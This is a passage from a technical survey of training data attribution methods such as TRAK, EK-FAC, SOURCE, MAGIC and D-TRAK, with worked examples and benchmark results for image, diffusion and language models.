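These numbers are modest, but random subsets are a hard test because their predicted outputs are usually close together. With an LDS of 0.413, the chance of ordering two subsets correctly rises from 64 per cent for random subsets to about 91 per cent when one has a predicted output two standard deviations above the average and the other two below. This helps explain why scores with a low LDS can still be useful for choosing data, since a user who selects the highest-scoring examples deliberately creates a large predicted difference. The calculation assumes that the scores are equally reliable for subsets that no random draw would produce, and this assumption needs to be tested separately.

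Part of the difference between tasks also comes from noise in the test. The raw 100-model scores are 0.41 for CIFAR-10 and 0.59 for QNLI. Given the noise levels that Vary and colleagues measured for these tasks, the scores would be about 0.54 and 0.60 if the evaluator could average over unlimited training runs. TRAK may therefore work almost as well on CIFAR-10 as on QNLI.

### EK-FAC influence functions

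TRAK had the best balance of accuracy and cost among the methods that Park and colleagues tested in early 2023. Later that year, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied a stronger form of influence function to language models. It uses a curvature approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which covers many layers without a slow iterative solver. It works as follows:

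1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links different layers.
2. As in K-FAC, estimate one small matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its output gradients. Their eigenvectors give a set of directions for the layer's parameters.
3. Measure the average squared gradient in each direction, and use it as the curvature.
4. Divide the query's gradient in each direction by the curvature plus a damping term, then take the dot product with each training example's gradient.

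Step 3 is the improvement on K-FAC. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, and two training examples have inputs 1 and 3 and output gradients 3 and 1. The weight's gradient is the input times the output gradient, which is 3 for both examples, so the average squared gradient is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25. It overestimates the curvature here because it treats inputs and output gradients as independent.

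EK-FAC and TRAK simplify the curvature differently. TRAK's matrix includes interactions between layers but is computed from randomly projected gradients, whereas EK-FAC uses the full gradients but omits those interactions.

Vary and colleagues used EK-FAC to attribute the outputs of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.464 with scores averaged over ten models, and earlier work on the same setup had reported 0.468, so the result seems reproducible. These figures aren't directly comparable with TRAK's results above, which come from different models and tasks.

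### Differentiating through training

Influence functions and TRAK use a trained model to estimate how its parameters would change if the training data were different. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the effect of each training example through the training run that produced the model.

The short training run from the TracIn example shows how this works. It starts at θ = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on 1, then 2, then 6. Each step on an example x changes θ to 0.8θ + 0.2x, so training ends at 1.648. The step on the 1 raises θ by 0.2. Each of the two later steps multiplies this difference by 0.8, leaving 0.128 at the end. Retraining without the 1 ends at 1.52, which is exactly 0.128 lower.

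The standard influence function for the fully trained model gives the 1 an effect of −0.67, because the 1 lowers the average that training would eventually reach. After a single pass, though, the 1 has raised θ. Unrolling correctly gives a positive effect because it doesn't assume that training has finished.

The calculation can also run backwards. The multiplier is 1 at the last step and is multiplied by 0.8 for each step back. The effect of the 6 is therefore the full 1.088 that its step added, the effect of the 2 is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, and the effect of the 1 is 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128. One backward pass gives the effects of all the training examples on one output. In a large network, however, this pass needs the parameters from every training step, which take too much memory to store.

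*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that takes less compute. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature follow the same distribution throughout each segment. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments), and it uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

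Within a segment, the repeated multiplications then have a simple formula. For K steps of size η and a direction with curvature h, an influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/h, while unrolling with constant curvature multiplies it by

(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ)/h.

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and K = 100 training steps, the influence function's multiplier and the unrolled one agree almost exactly when the curvature h is 1. When h is 0.001, the influence function's multiplier is 1,000 and the unrolled one is about 10. The influence function greatly exaggerates the effect because 100 steps are too few to move the parameters far in such a flat direction. In SOURCE, the length of training limits these large values, much as damping does in influence functions.

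SOURCE can also handle training in several stages by giving each stage its own segment. A model trained on one dataset and then another may no longer fit the first well, but influence functions computed on the combined data assume that it fits both. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicts the results of retraining better than existing methods in regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. The advantage was clearest for models that hadn't converged or had been trained in stages.

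### MAGIC and exact influence

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the backward pass exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY that saves a few states from training and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, REPLAY keeps about log T states in memory and takes about T + T log T steps of computation. The result, called a metagradient, contains the rate at which the chosen output changes with the weight of each training example.

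TRAK estimates how a new model trained on different data would behave on average, while MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different but its starting parameters and data order had stayed the same. Keeping these fixed removes the random variation between training runs that no attribution method can predict.

In their main test, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data and retrained with the same random choices. They used TRAK and EK-FAC as baselines throughout. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the baselines. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 on the effects of removing fine-tuning data, while the baselines did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size. TRAK's and EK-FAC's were wrong by at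 least an order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to fit on the same plots.

These results are much better than anything TRAK has achieved, but the 0.25 isn't a fair measure of how well TRAK estimates the average effect across models. Even a perfect estimate of that average can be a poor prediction for one model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect predictions for many individual models, however, would give perfect predictions of the average. Ilyas also co-wrote the TRAK paper, so a poor understanding of the baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

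MAGIC has several practical limits:

- **Cost per output.** Each test example needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For CIFAR-10 this was 15 minutes on one A100, so 2,000 test images would take about three weeks. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK is much slower for a single test image. But in the 2023 timings it took 20 minutes to score the entire test set with 20 models, so the comparison depends heavily on TRAK's settings.
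- **Smooth training.** Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures don't behave this way. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to modify them. Another solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.
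- **Large deletions.** MAGIC extrapolates from the full training set in a straight line. Its LDS falls as the share of removed data increases from 1 to 20 per cent.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe, and that the multiplier in the backward pass can overflow over a full training run. If the multiplier grows by 1 per cent at each step, it reaches about 10⁴³ after 10,000 steps, which is above the standard 32-bit format's maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) combines metagradients with sketching, a family of compression methods that includes random projection.

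Much of the evidence comes from two overlapping groups of researchers. Ilyas worked on datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC, and Roger Grosse worked on EK-FAC, SOURCE and the noise study by Vary and colleagues. Outside researchers can now compare the methods more easily. *dattri* (2024) is a software library that includes several attribution methods and LDS, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a version for large language models. Vary and colleagues also published the outputs of their retrained models, including 40 runs on each of 300 CIFAR-10 subsets. Anyone can use these to test a new method without retraining 12,000 networks.

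### Subset size and seed noise

An LDS depends on how much data the test removes. TRAK's main test removed half, whereas an engineer may want to delete a few hundred examples out of 50,000. To check whether TRAK's scores worked only for half-size subsets, Park and colleagues tested CIFAR-2 scores on subsets with 75 per cent of the data. The scores were still predictive, and test images with a high LDS at one subset size usually had a high LDS at the other. The LDS values were lower overall, at least partly because this test used only one model per subset.

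Seed noise matters more when the test removes less data. If the effects of training examples add up, removing a random 1 per cent produces about 25 times less variance in the output than removing a random half. On CIFAR-10, training noise has 3.43 times the variance of the signal in the half-size test. With 1 per cent removed and the same noise, the ratio would be about 87. Even perfect predictions of the average effect would then correlate at only about 0.1 with the outputs of single retrained models, or 0.23 with averages of five. This estimate is rough, but it shows why MAGIC's test needs fixed random choices. For the same reason, an engineer who deletes a random 1 per cent of the data and retrains once can learn very little about the effect on a single prediction.

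Researchers also use different numbers of training runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three runs each, while Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with five to 100 runs each. If a method's scores had a true correlation of 0.5 with the average outputs on CIFAR-10, the measured correlation would be about 0.34 with three runs per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.49 with 100. Two papers could therefore report correlations that differ by this much even if their attribution methods were equally accurate.

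Vary and colleagues propose a correction that needs only two runs per subset. The differences between runs on the same subset give an estimate of the noise variance. The signal variance is the variance of the averaged outputs minus the noise variance divided by the number of runs. For example, if the averages of two runs have a variance of 1.5 and the noise variance is 2, the signal variance is 1.5 − 2/2 = 0.5. A measured correlation of 0.3 then becomes 0.3 × √(1.5/0.5) = 0.52. They could also estimate the usual five-run LDS from two runs per subset, with two to five times fewer retrained models.

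Using too few subsets also biases the LDS towards zero. At an LDS of about 0.4, the bias is roughly 0.08 with four subsets and 0.004 with 100, so it hardly affects the main TRAK results. Vary and colleagues also provide a correction for this bias. With it, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it.

### Finding a few decisive examples

A method can have a high LDS and still miss the training example that matters most. Suppose one training example changes an output by 1, and 10,000 others each change it by 0.02, half up and half down. Across random half-size subsets, each example contributes to the output's variance in proportion to its squared effect, so the large effect contributes 1 part and the small ones together contribute 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 parts. A method that finds all the small effects but misses the large one would have a correlation of √(4/5) = 0.89 with the true outputs. An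 engineer looking for a faulty example would prefer a method that finds only the large effect, but its correlation would be √(1/5) = 0.45.

Interactions cause another problem. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that training examples can combine in different ways and still have the same individual scores. Suppose that in one case a model needs both A and B to get an answer right, and in another case either is enough:

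| Training set contains | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, including A raises the output by 0.5 on average over the four subsets, and so does including B. The best additive scores are therefore 0.5 each, and their LDS is 0.82 in both cases. But deleting A from the full training set makes the model lose the correct answer in the first case and doesn't change its output in the second.

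A removal test directly checks whether a prediction depends on the highest-ranked training examples. One version, the brittleness test described in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), counts how many of those examples must be removed before a retrained model gets the test example wrong. When Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 models was about as effective as datamodels from 50,000 models, even though the two methods' scores are only weakly correlated. TRAK's rankings therefore seem good enough to find groups of images that a prediction depends on.

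Bae and colleagues used a similar test for SOURCE. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the highest-ranked training examples and retrained several times to average out the noise. They report that SOURCE was better than existing methods at finding groups of training examples whose removal changed the prediction.

If retraining without a group of examples changes the prediction, this shows that the prediction depended on that group, though removing a smaller group might have been enough. If the prediction doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the prediction may depend on so many training examples that no small group matters, or the method may have missed a small group that does.

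## What has it been used for in image models?

Researchers have used TRAK's scores to find the training images that influenced a single prediction, improve accuracy for groups on which a model did poorly, and trace generated images to training data. They checked all three uses by removing training images and retraining the model. The evidence for other uses is less direct, because researchers checked the images selected with TRAK against known labels or for shared content, or only looked at them.

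### Finding the images that a prediction depends on

A prediction is brittle if removing a few training images would reverse it, and Ilyas and colleagues used removal tests to find such images.

Suppose a test image has a margin of 1.2 and the three highest-scoring training images have scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. If the scores were exact and additive, removing those three images would lower the margin by 1.3 and reverse the prediction. Datamodel scores can suggest how many images to remove because they are on the same scale as the output, but TRAK's scores aren't, so the user has to retrain with several different numbers of images removed.

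The best method reverses the most predictions by removing a given number of training images. By this measure, TRAK with 100 models roughly matched datamodels with 50,000 on CIFAR-10. TRAK's models were each trained on a random subset of the data, but the scores remained useful when Park and colleagues removed images from the much larger full training set.

### Comparing two training procedures

Two training procedures can produce models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, introduced a method of the same name to find such differences without guessing in advance what they are. It works as follows:

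1. Compute a datamodel for each test image under both procedures, and scale each list of weights to length 1.
2. Subtract from the first list its projection onto the second. The remainder describes training images that matter only under the first procedure.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to find patterns that many remainders share.
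4. Look at the test images that best match each pattern, and guess what feature they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other images and measure how much it changes the predictions of each procedure's models.

For example, suppose a test image has weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0) on three training images under the first procedure and (1, 0, 0) under the second. The remainder is (0, 0.8, 0), so only the first procedure relies on the second training image.

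Shah and colleagues found these differences in average confidence:

| Feature added | Predicted class | Change under one procedure | Change under the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +15% with data augmentation | +1% without |
| Yellow patch | Landbird | +12% when training from scratch | −4% with pre-training on ImageNet |
| Human face | Landbird | +4% with pre-training on ImageNet | −1% when training from scratch |
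| Window-like pattern | Truck | +7% with a smaller learning rate | +2% with a larger one |

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, raised test accuracy from 81 to 89 per cent in the spider experiment. It also made the models rely more on webs, which an engineer could not have seen from test accuracy alone.

The last step is good evidence that the models respond differently to the feature. But it changes the input images, not the training data, so it doesn't show that removing the training images with webs would stop the models from relying on webs.

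Park and colleagues repeated the data augmentation study with TRAK scores from 100 models and k = 1,000. They report that ModelDiff found similar features with a hundredth of the computation.

### Removing images that harm one group

Suppose a classifier predicts whether the person in a photo is old or young, and most of the training photos show old men or young women. The model can use gender as a shortcut, which works for most people but fails for old women and young men. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

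Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to find and remove the training images that lower this accuracy. D3M needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training set. For each group g, it averages the TRAK scores of the group's validation images to get τ(g)ᵢ, the effect of training image i on that group. It then combines the groups into one alignment score:

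Aᵢ = (sum over g of exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ) / (sum over g of exp(ℓ_g)),

where ℓ_g is the model's loss on group g. Groups with a higher loss count for more. D3M removes every training image with a negative alignment score and retrains.

For example, suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their shares of the total weight are 0.27 and 0.73. A training image with an effect of +0.5 on the first group and −0.3 on the second has an alignment score of 0.27 × 0.5 − 0.73 × 0.3 = −0.08, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, the score would be +0.1 and D3M would keep it.

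Jain and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with photos of celebrities (CelebA) and on Waterbirds, in which the background often gives away the type of bird. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| JTT | Validation set | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% |
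| DFR | Validation set | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Balancing by removal | Both sets | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
| Balancing by reweighting | Both sets | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% |
| GroupDRO | Both sets | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% |

JTT gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data, and GroupDRO trains directly on the worst group's loss.

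D3M had a higher worst-group accuracy on all three tasks than balancing by removal, which deletes images until all groups are the same size. On CelebA-Age, it also removed 2.4 times fewer images. These results are strong evidence that the TRAK scores are useful, because the accuracies come from models retrained on the selected data. But D3M takes more computation, since Jain and colleagues used 100 models to compute the scores. An engineer who already has group labels for the training set might reasonably try balancing first.

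Auto-D3M needs no group labels. It assumes that predictions for a group the model classifies poorly depend on different training images from predictions for the rest of the class. Within each class, it splits the validation images into two groups along the direction in which their TRAK scores vary most. Jain and colleagues set the cutoff so that the worse group contains 35 per cent of the class. Auto-D3M matched D3M on CelebA-Age but scored about 6 points lower on the other two tasks. It can't work for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own mistakes.

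### Mislabelled and poisoned images

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, looked for mislabelled images with the same kind of test that Pruthi and colleagues used for TracIn. They changed 10 per cent of the labels on 50,000 ImageNet images and ranked the images by normalised self-influence (an image's influence on its own loss). They then measured the probability that a random mislabelled image ranked above a random correctly labelled one, which would be 50 per cent if the ranking were random.

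| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 71% |
| TRAK | 60% | 80% |

TRAK did better than TracIn on both networks, but on ResNet-18 it was only slightly better than chance. The test measures whether the ranking would help a person find mislabeled images, not whether removing them improves a retrained model.

The comparison includes only attribution methods. A simple alternative is to rank the images by 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This needs no gradients, and TRAK's formula already contains the same factor. The score of a training image for its own output is

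φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

In the earlier example with training examples A, B and C, the first factor is 2/3 for all three, so TRAK's self-influence ranks them exactly as 1 − pᵢ does. In a real dataset the first factor varies, so the two rankings can differ, but an engineer should check that self-influence finds more wrong labels than 1 − pᵢ alone before spending compute on the gradients.

Poisoned images are harder to find this way. An attacker adds or alters them to make the model fail on chosen inputs, for instance by teaching it to associate a small pattern with the wrong class. If the model learns this association well, pᵢ is close to 1, so both TRAK's weight and the simple baseline are close to zero. One solution is GAS, a method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that replaces TracIn's dot products with cosine similarities, which depend on the direction of the gradients but not their length.

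Park and colleagues cite Hammoudeh and Lowd's work as an example of detecting poisoned or mislabelled data. When Park and colleagues tested Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, GAS, it predicted the results of retraining no better than TracIn. But the score they used, LDS, isn't a good test of poison detection, because a few decisive images may have little effect on it. They didn't evaluate TRAK on detection tasks because they were concerned that the results would depend too much on the details of each task.

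### Image-caption pairs in CLIP

Park and colleagues also used TRAK to study which training examples lead a CLIP model to match a particular image with its caption. They trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photos, and computed the scores with 100 models and k = 20,000.

They then tested the scores on 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set:

1. For each pair, remove the training examples with the highest scores.
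2. Retrain the model from scratch ten times.
3. Measure how much the similarity between the image and its caption falls, on average.

They divided each similarity by the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles across the dataset, so a fall of 0.1 is a tenth of that range. These are the results of removing 400 examples, which is less than 0.5 per cent of the training set:

| How the 400 examples were chosen | Fall in normalised similarity |
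|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | No significant effect |

The TracIn result shows that removing 400 examples does not by itself break the association. Removing the examples TRAK chose had more than three times the effect of removing the nearest neighbours, so TRAK found an influence that mostly can't be found by similarity.

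The individual examples show the same difference. For one target, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear, but TRAK gave it a negative score, meaning it made the association harder to learn. Another target showed giraffes, but its caption mentioned animals without naming giraffes. Its nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top examples had captions containing "a couple of animals" and didn't always show giraffes. A person choosing by eye would probably have preferred the nearest neighbours, even though removing such examples had much less effect.

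### Why a generated image has no single output function

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the network receives an image with random noise ε added and predicts that noise as ε_θ. The usual loss is the average of ‖ε_θ − ε‖² over many images, noise levels and random draws of noise. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

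For a classifier, the log-odds of the correct class are a natural output to explain, but a generated image has no correct class, and its background and main object may come from different training images. The probability of generating the whole image is hard to use instead because diffusion models normally give only a bound on it. Taking gradients through the entire generation process would also require a lot of computation.

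Checking the result is difficult too. If you retrain a model without certain images and generate from the same noise, you get a different picture, and it isn't obvious how to measure the difference. Changing the colour of the sky could alter as many pixels as changing a horse into a dog.

### Journey-TRAK

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, which later papers call Journey-TRAK, that attributes each step of the generation process separately rather than the finished image as a whole. At a given step, the partly denoised image could still lead to many different final images. The method estimates how each training image affects the model's probability of producing images from that range. Each step needs only one backward pass through the network.

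This also makes it possible to study individual features. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the generation of a horse at different steps, completed it many times from each one, and used a classifier to count how often the result was a horse. Steps count down to zero, and the proportion of horses rose mostly between steps 650 and 500. An engineer who wants to know where the horse came from can therefore attribute just that small part of the process.

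The top-ranked training images changed as generation progressed. Images with high positive scores began to show horses around step 575, when the feature first appeared. After about step 500, images with strongly negative scores showed horses too. By then the model was already going to generate a horse, so these images were probably pushing the output towards a different one. The same training image can have a positive score early in generation and a negative score later.

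Georgiev and colleagues tested the scores with LDS and by retraining models without the highest-ranked images. They report that both tests supported the attributions for small models trained on CIFAR-10 and larger text-to-image models trained on MS COCO.

### D-TRAK

*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* attributes the finished image to training examples. The researchers found by accident that TRAK gave better scores when they replaced the training loss, the obvious choice of model output function, with other functions. This held even when the aim was still to predict the training loss of retrained models. They called the resulting method D-TRAK.

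The table shows the LDS for generated images on CIFAR-2. Each column gives the number of noise levels used to estimate the gradients.

| Function used for the gradients | 10 levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Bound on the image's probability | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.239 |
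| Average entry of the predicted noise | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.159 |

The squared length ‖ε_θ‖² measures how much noise the network predicts, regardless of whether the prediction is right. It did much better than the training loss, even though it isn't an obvious measure of how well the model fits an image. The bound on the image's probability has a clear theoretical meaning but did worst in all three columns. The results for the largest entry show that an arbitrary function isn't always better.

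D-TRAK also did best on larger tasks. In the next table, the CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch, and the ArtBench models are versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings. All the gradient methods used 100 noise levels.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
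| TracIn | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Journey-TRAK | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |

Visual similarity is a poor guide to what retraining would do, so similar-looking training images aren't good evidence of where a generated image came from. Journey-TRAK explains partly denoised images, but this test uses finished ones, so its lower scores don't mean that it fails at its own task.

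D-TRAK's advantage also depends on the settings. The table uses the final checkpoint, which is D-TRAK's best but not TRAK's. With its own best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels, TRAK did about as well as D-TRAK on ArtBench-2. But finding that checkpoint requires computing the attributions repeatedly, and computing 1,000 gradients per image would be impractical for most users.

A removal test gave the same ranking. For each of 60 generated images, the researchers removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained the model, and generated a new image from the same noise. They also removed 1,000 random images as a control. The median CLIP similarity between the old and new images was lower for D-TRAK than for TRAK on all three datasets (0.88 against 0.94 on CIFAR-2, 0.90 against 0.94 on CelebA faces, and 0.77 against 0.84 on ArtBench-2). This means the images D-TRAK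 selected had more effect on the result.

### What D-TRAK means for the linearisation argument

The weak baseline in D-TRAK's experiments uses the training loss as the output function, despite Park and colleagues' advice not to linearise the loss. For a diffusion model, following this advice would probably mean linearising the predicted noise and treating the squared error separately, but the baseline linearises both. D-TRAK's results are therefore weaker evidence against the reasoning behind TRAK's linear approximation than they seem.

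Comparing the gradients suggests why this hurts. Leaving out the averages over noise, they are

- for the training loss: 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ;
- for the squared length: 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ.

The gradients of the training loss and of the prediction's squared length both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the prediction changes with the parameters. The loss gradient multiplies it by the prediction error, which is small in a well-trained model and varies with the noise drawn. Suppose the true noise is 1.0 for two training images, the network predicts 0.9 for one and 1.1 for the other, and both predictions have a slope of 1. The loss gradients are −0.2 and +0.2, so the two images appear to have opposite effects. The gradients of the squared length are 1.8 and 2.2, so the images appear similar.

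*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* tests this idea by multiplying ∇ε_θ by ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε for values of η from 0 to 1. Setting η to 0.5 gives TRAK, and 1 gives D-TRAK. The LDS was lowest at TRAK's setting and rose towards both ends, so even multiplying by the true noise alone (η = 0) worked better than multiplying by the error. TRAK also gained more from averaging over many noise levels, as you would expect if random errors were hiding much of its signal.

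This supports linearising the predicted noise, but it doesn't fully explain D-TRAK. TRAK's formula estimates the effect of training images on the output whose gradients it uses, so its derivation doesn't explain why gradients of the predicted noise's length should forecast changes in the training loss. The D-TRAK researchers say they have no satisfactory explanation, and conclude that theoretically motivated choices aren't necessarily the best in practice. An output function therefore needs testing against retrained models even when the theory favours it.

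Later results make the theory look more useful. In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced DAS (Diffusion Attribution Score), whose output function they derived specifically for diffusion models. When Li and colleagues compared DAS with D-TRAK, DAS had a higher LDS on three of four datasets, including 0.305 against 0.227 on ArtBench-2, and almost the same LDS on the fourth.

### Learning which layers to use

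Attribution methods usually combine the gradients from all of a network's layers, but some layers are more informative than others. Li and colleagues divided the trainable parameters of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model into 128 groups and computed D-TRAK scores from each group alone. The LDS was highest for two of the blocks that increase the image's resolution and very low for many shallow layers.

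They therefore learn a weight for each group of parameters. Suppose one training image scores 2 from the early layers and 0 from the late ones, while another scores 0.5 and 1. With equal weights of 1, the first image ranks higher, with a total of 2 against 1.5. With weights of 0.2 for the early layers and 0.8 for the late ones, the second ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.4.

No one knows the true influences, so the method learns from its own rankings. It chooses weights that maximise

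(average score of the top k training images) / (length of the list of all scores),

and updates the top k as the weights change. This favours layers that make a few training images stand out from the rest. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute once the gradients are ready.

The obvious danger is that the method could simply become more confident in its own mistakes. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the LDS on images that they hadn't used to learn the weights:

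| Task and method | LDS without weights | LDS with weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18: TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18: TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16: TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16: TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| ArtBench-2, diffusion: TRAK | 0.184 | 0.222 |
| ArtBench-2, diffusion: D-TRAK | 0.227 | 0.252 |
| ArtBench-2, diffusion: DAS | 0.305 | 0.316 |

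The weights helped in every case, though much less for DAS, the strongest method. With them, TracIn matched TRAK on ImageNet within the margin of error, even though TracIn does not use an inverse matrix. The inverse matrix may therefore work partly by balancing the layers, which a few learned weights can do with less computation.

The weights also improved the detection of mislabelled images. For TRAK, the chance of ranking a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one rose from 60 to 68 per cent on ResNet-18 and from 80 to 83 per cent on ViT-B/16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some biases from the method they start from, and that one weight per layer is a coarse adjustment.

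Separate sets of weights can focus on the subject, style or background of a generated image. Li and colleagues tested this with a model fine-tuned on 600 images, 20 for each of 30 subjects, styles and backgrounds. For a picture of a certain character in watercolour, for example, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked training images showed that character. The subject weights raised this share from 19 to 51 per cent for subjects that the researchers hadn't used to learn the weights. The style weights raised the corresponding share for styles from 62 to 73 per cent, and the background weights raised it for backgrounds from 18 to 27 per cent.

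This test measures shared content, not the effect of retraining. It counts all 20 images of a character as equally responsible for the character's appearance and counts no other image as responsible, even one that affected how the model draws the character.

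## What has it been used for in language models?

Researchers have used attribution scores in language models to trace factual answers to training passages, select training data, and find the fine-tuning examples behind harmful behaviour. Retraining experiments on small or fine-tuned models show that the scores identify influential text. But keyword search is better at finding passages that state a fact, and in some tests, methods that need no gradients did as well or better.

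### Tracing facts in mT5-small

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset that Akyurek and colleagues published in 2022. It contains about 1.56 million short passages from encyclopedia abstracts, with labels for the facts that each one states, and a set of queries that each ask for one fact. The test works as follows:

1. Fine-tune mT5-small on the passages by hiding the subject or object of a fact and training the model to fill it in.
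2. Keep the queries that the model answers correctly after fine-tuning but not before, since it must have learned these facts from the passages.
3. For each of these queries, mix the passages that state the fact with 300 others.
4. Rank the mixture by attribution score and record the position of the first passage that states the fact.

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the first correct passage. If the first correct passage comes 1st for one query, 4th for another and 10th for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45.

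TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn. But BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 0.77. BM25 ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain, with more weight for rare words. It doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had never trained on the passages.

Park and colleagues then ran a removal test. They chose 50 facts, deleted the passages that each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned mT5-small again on what was left. In a third version, they deleted every passage labelled as stating one of the facts. The original fine-tuned model answered all 50 queries correctly, and the model without fine-tuning answered none. These are the average results of eight models:

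| Passages removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All passages labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact, but removing the training examples it picked hurt the model's performance more than three times as much as removing BM25's. The two tests measure different things, which Park and colleagues call fact tracing and behaviour tracing. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, fact tracing looks for corroborative sources and behaviour tracing looks for contributive ones.

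The number of passages removed doesn't explain the result. TRAK and BM25 removed almost the same number, and although the labelled set was smaller, removing TRAK's choices also caused a larger fall per passage. The researchers didn't remove random passages as a control, so ordinary differences between training runs may account for part of each fall. But those differences would affect all three versions and couldn't easily produce the 24-point gap between TRAK and BM25.

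### Learning a fact from passages that don't state it

The third row of the table is the most surprising. With every labelled statement of the facts gone, the model still answered 88 per cent of the queries correctly. Park and colleagues give three possible explanations, which Akyurek and colleagues had also discussed:

- The labels may be wrong or incomplete, so some statements of the facts stayed in the training set.
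- The model may combine facts. A passage placing the largest pyramid in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt together answer the question of which country has the largest pyramid, but neither has the label for that fact.
- The model may learn from sentence patterns. A passage saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

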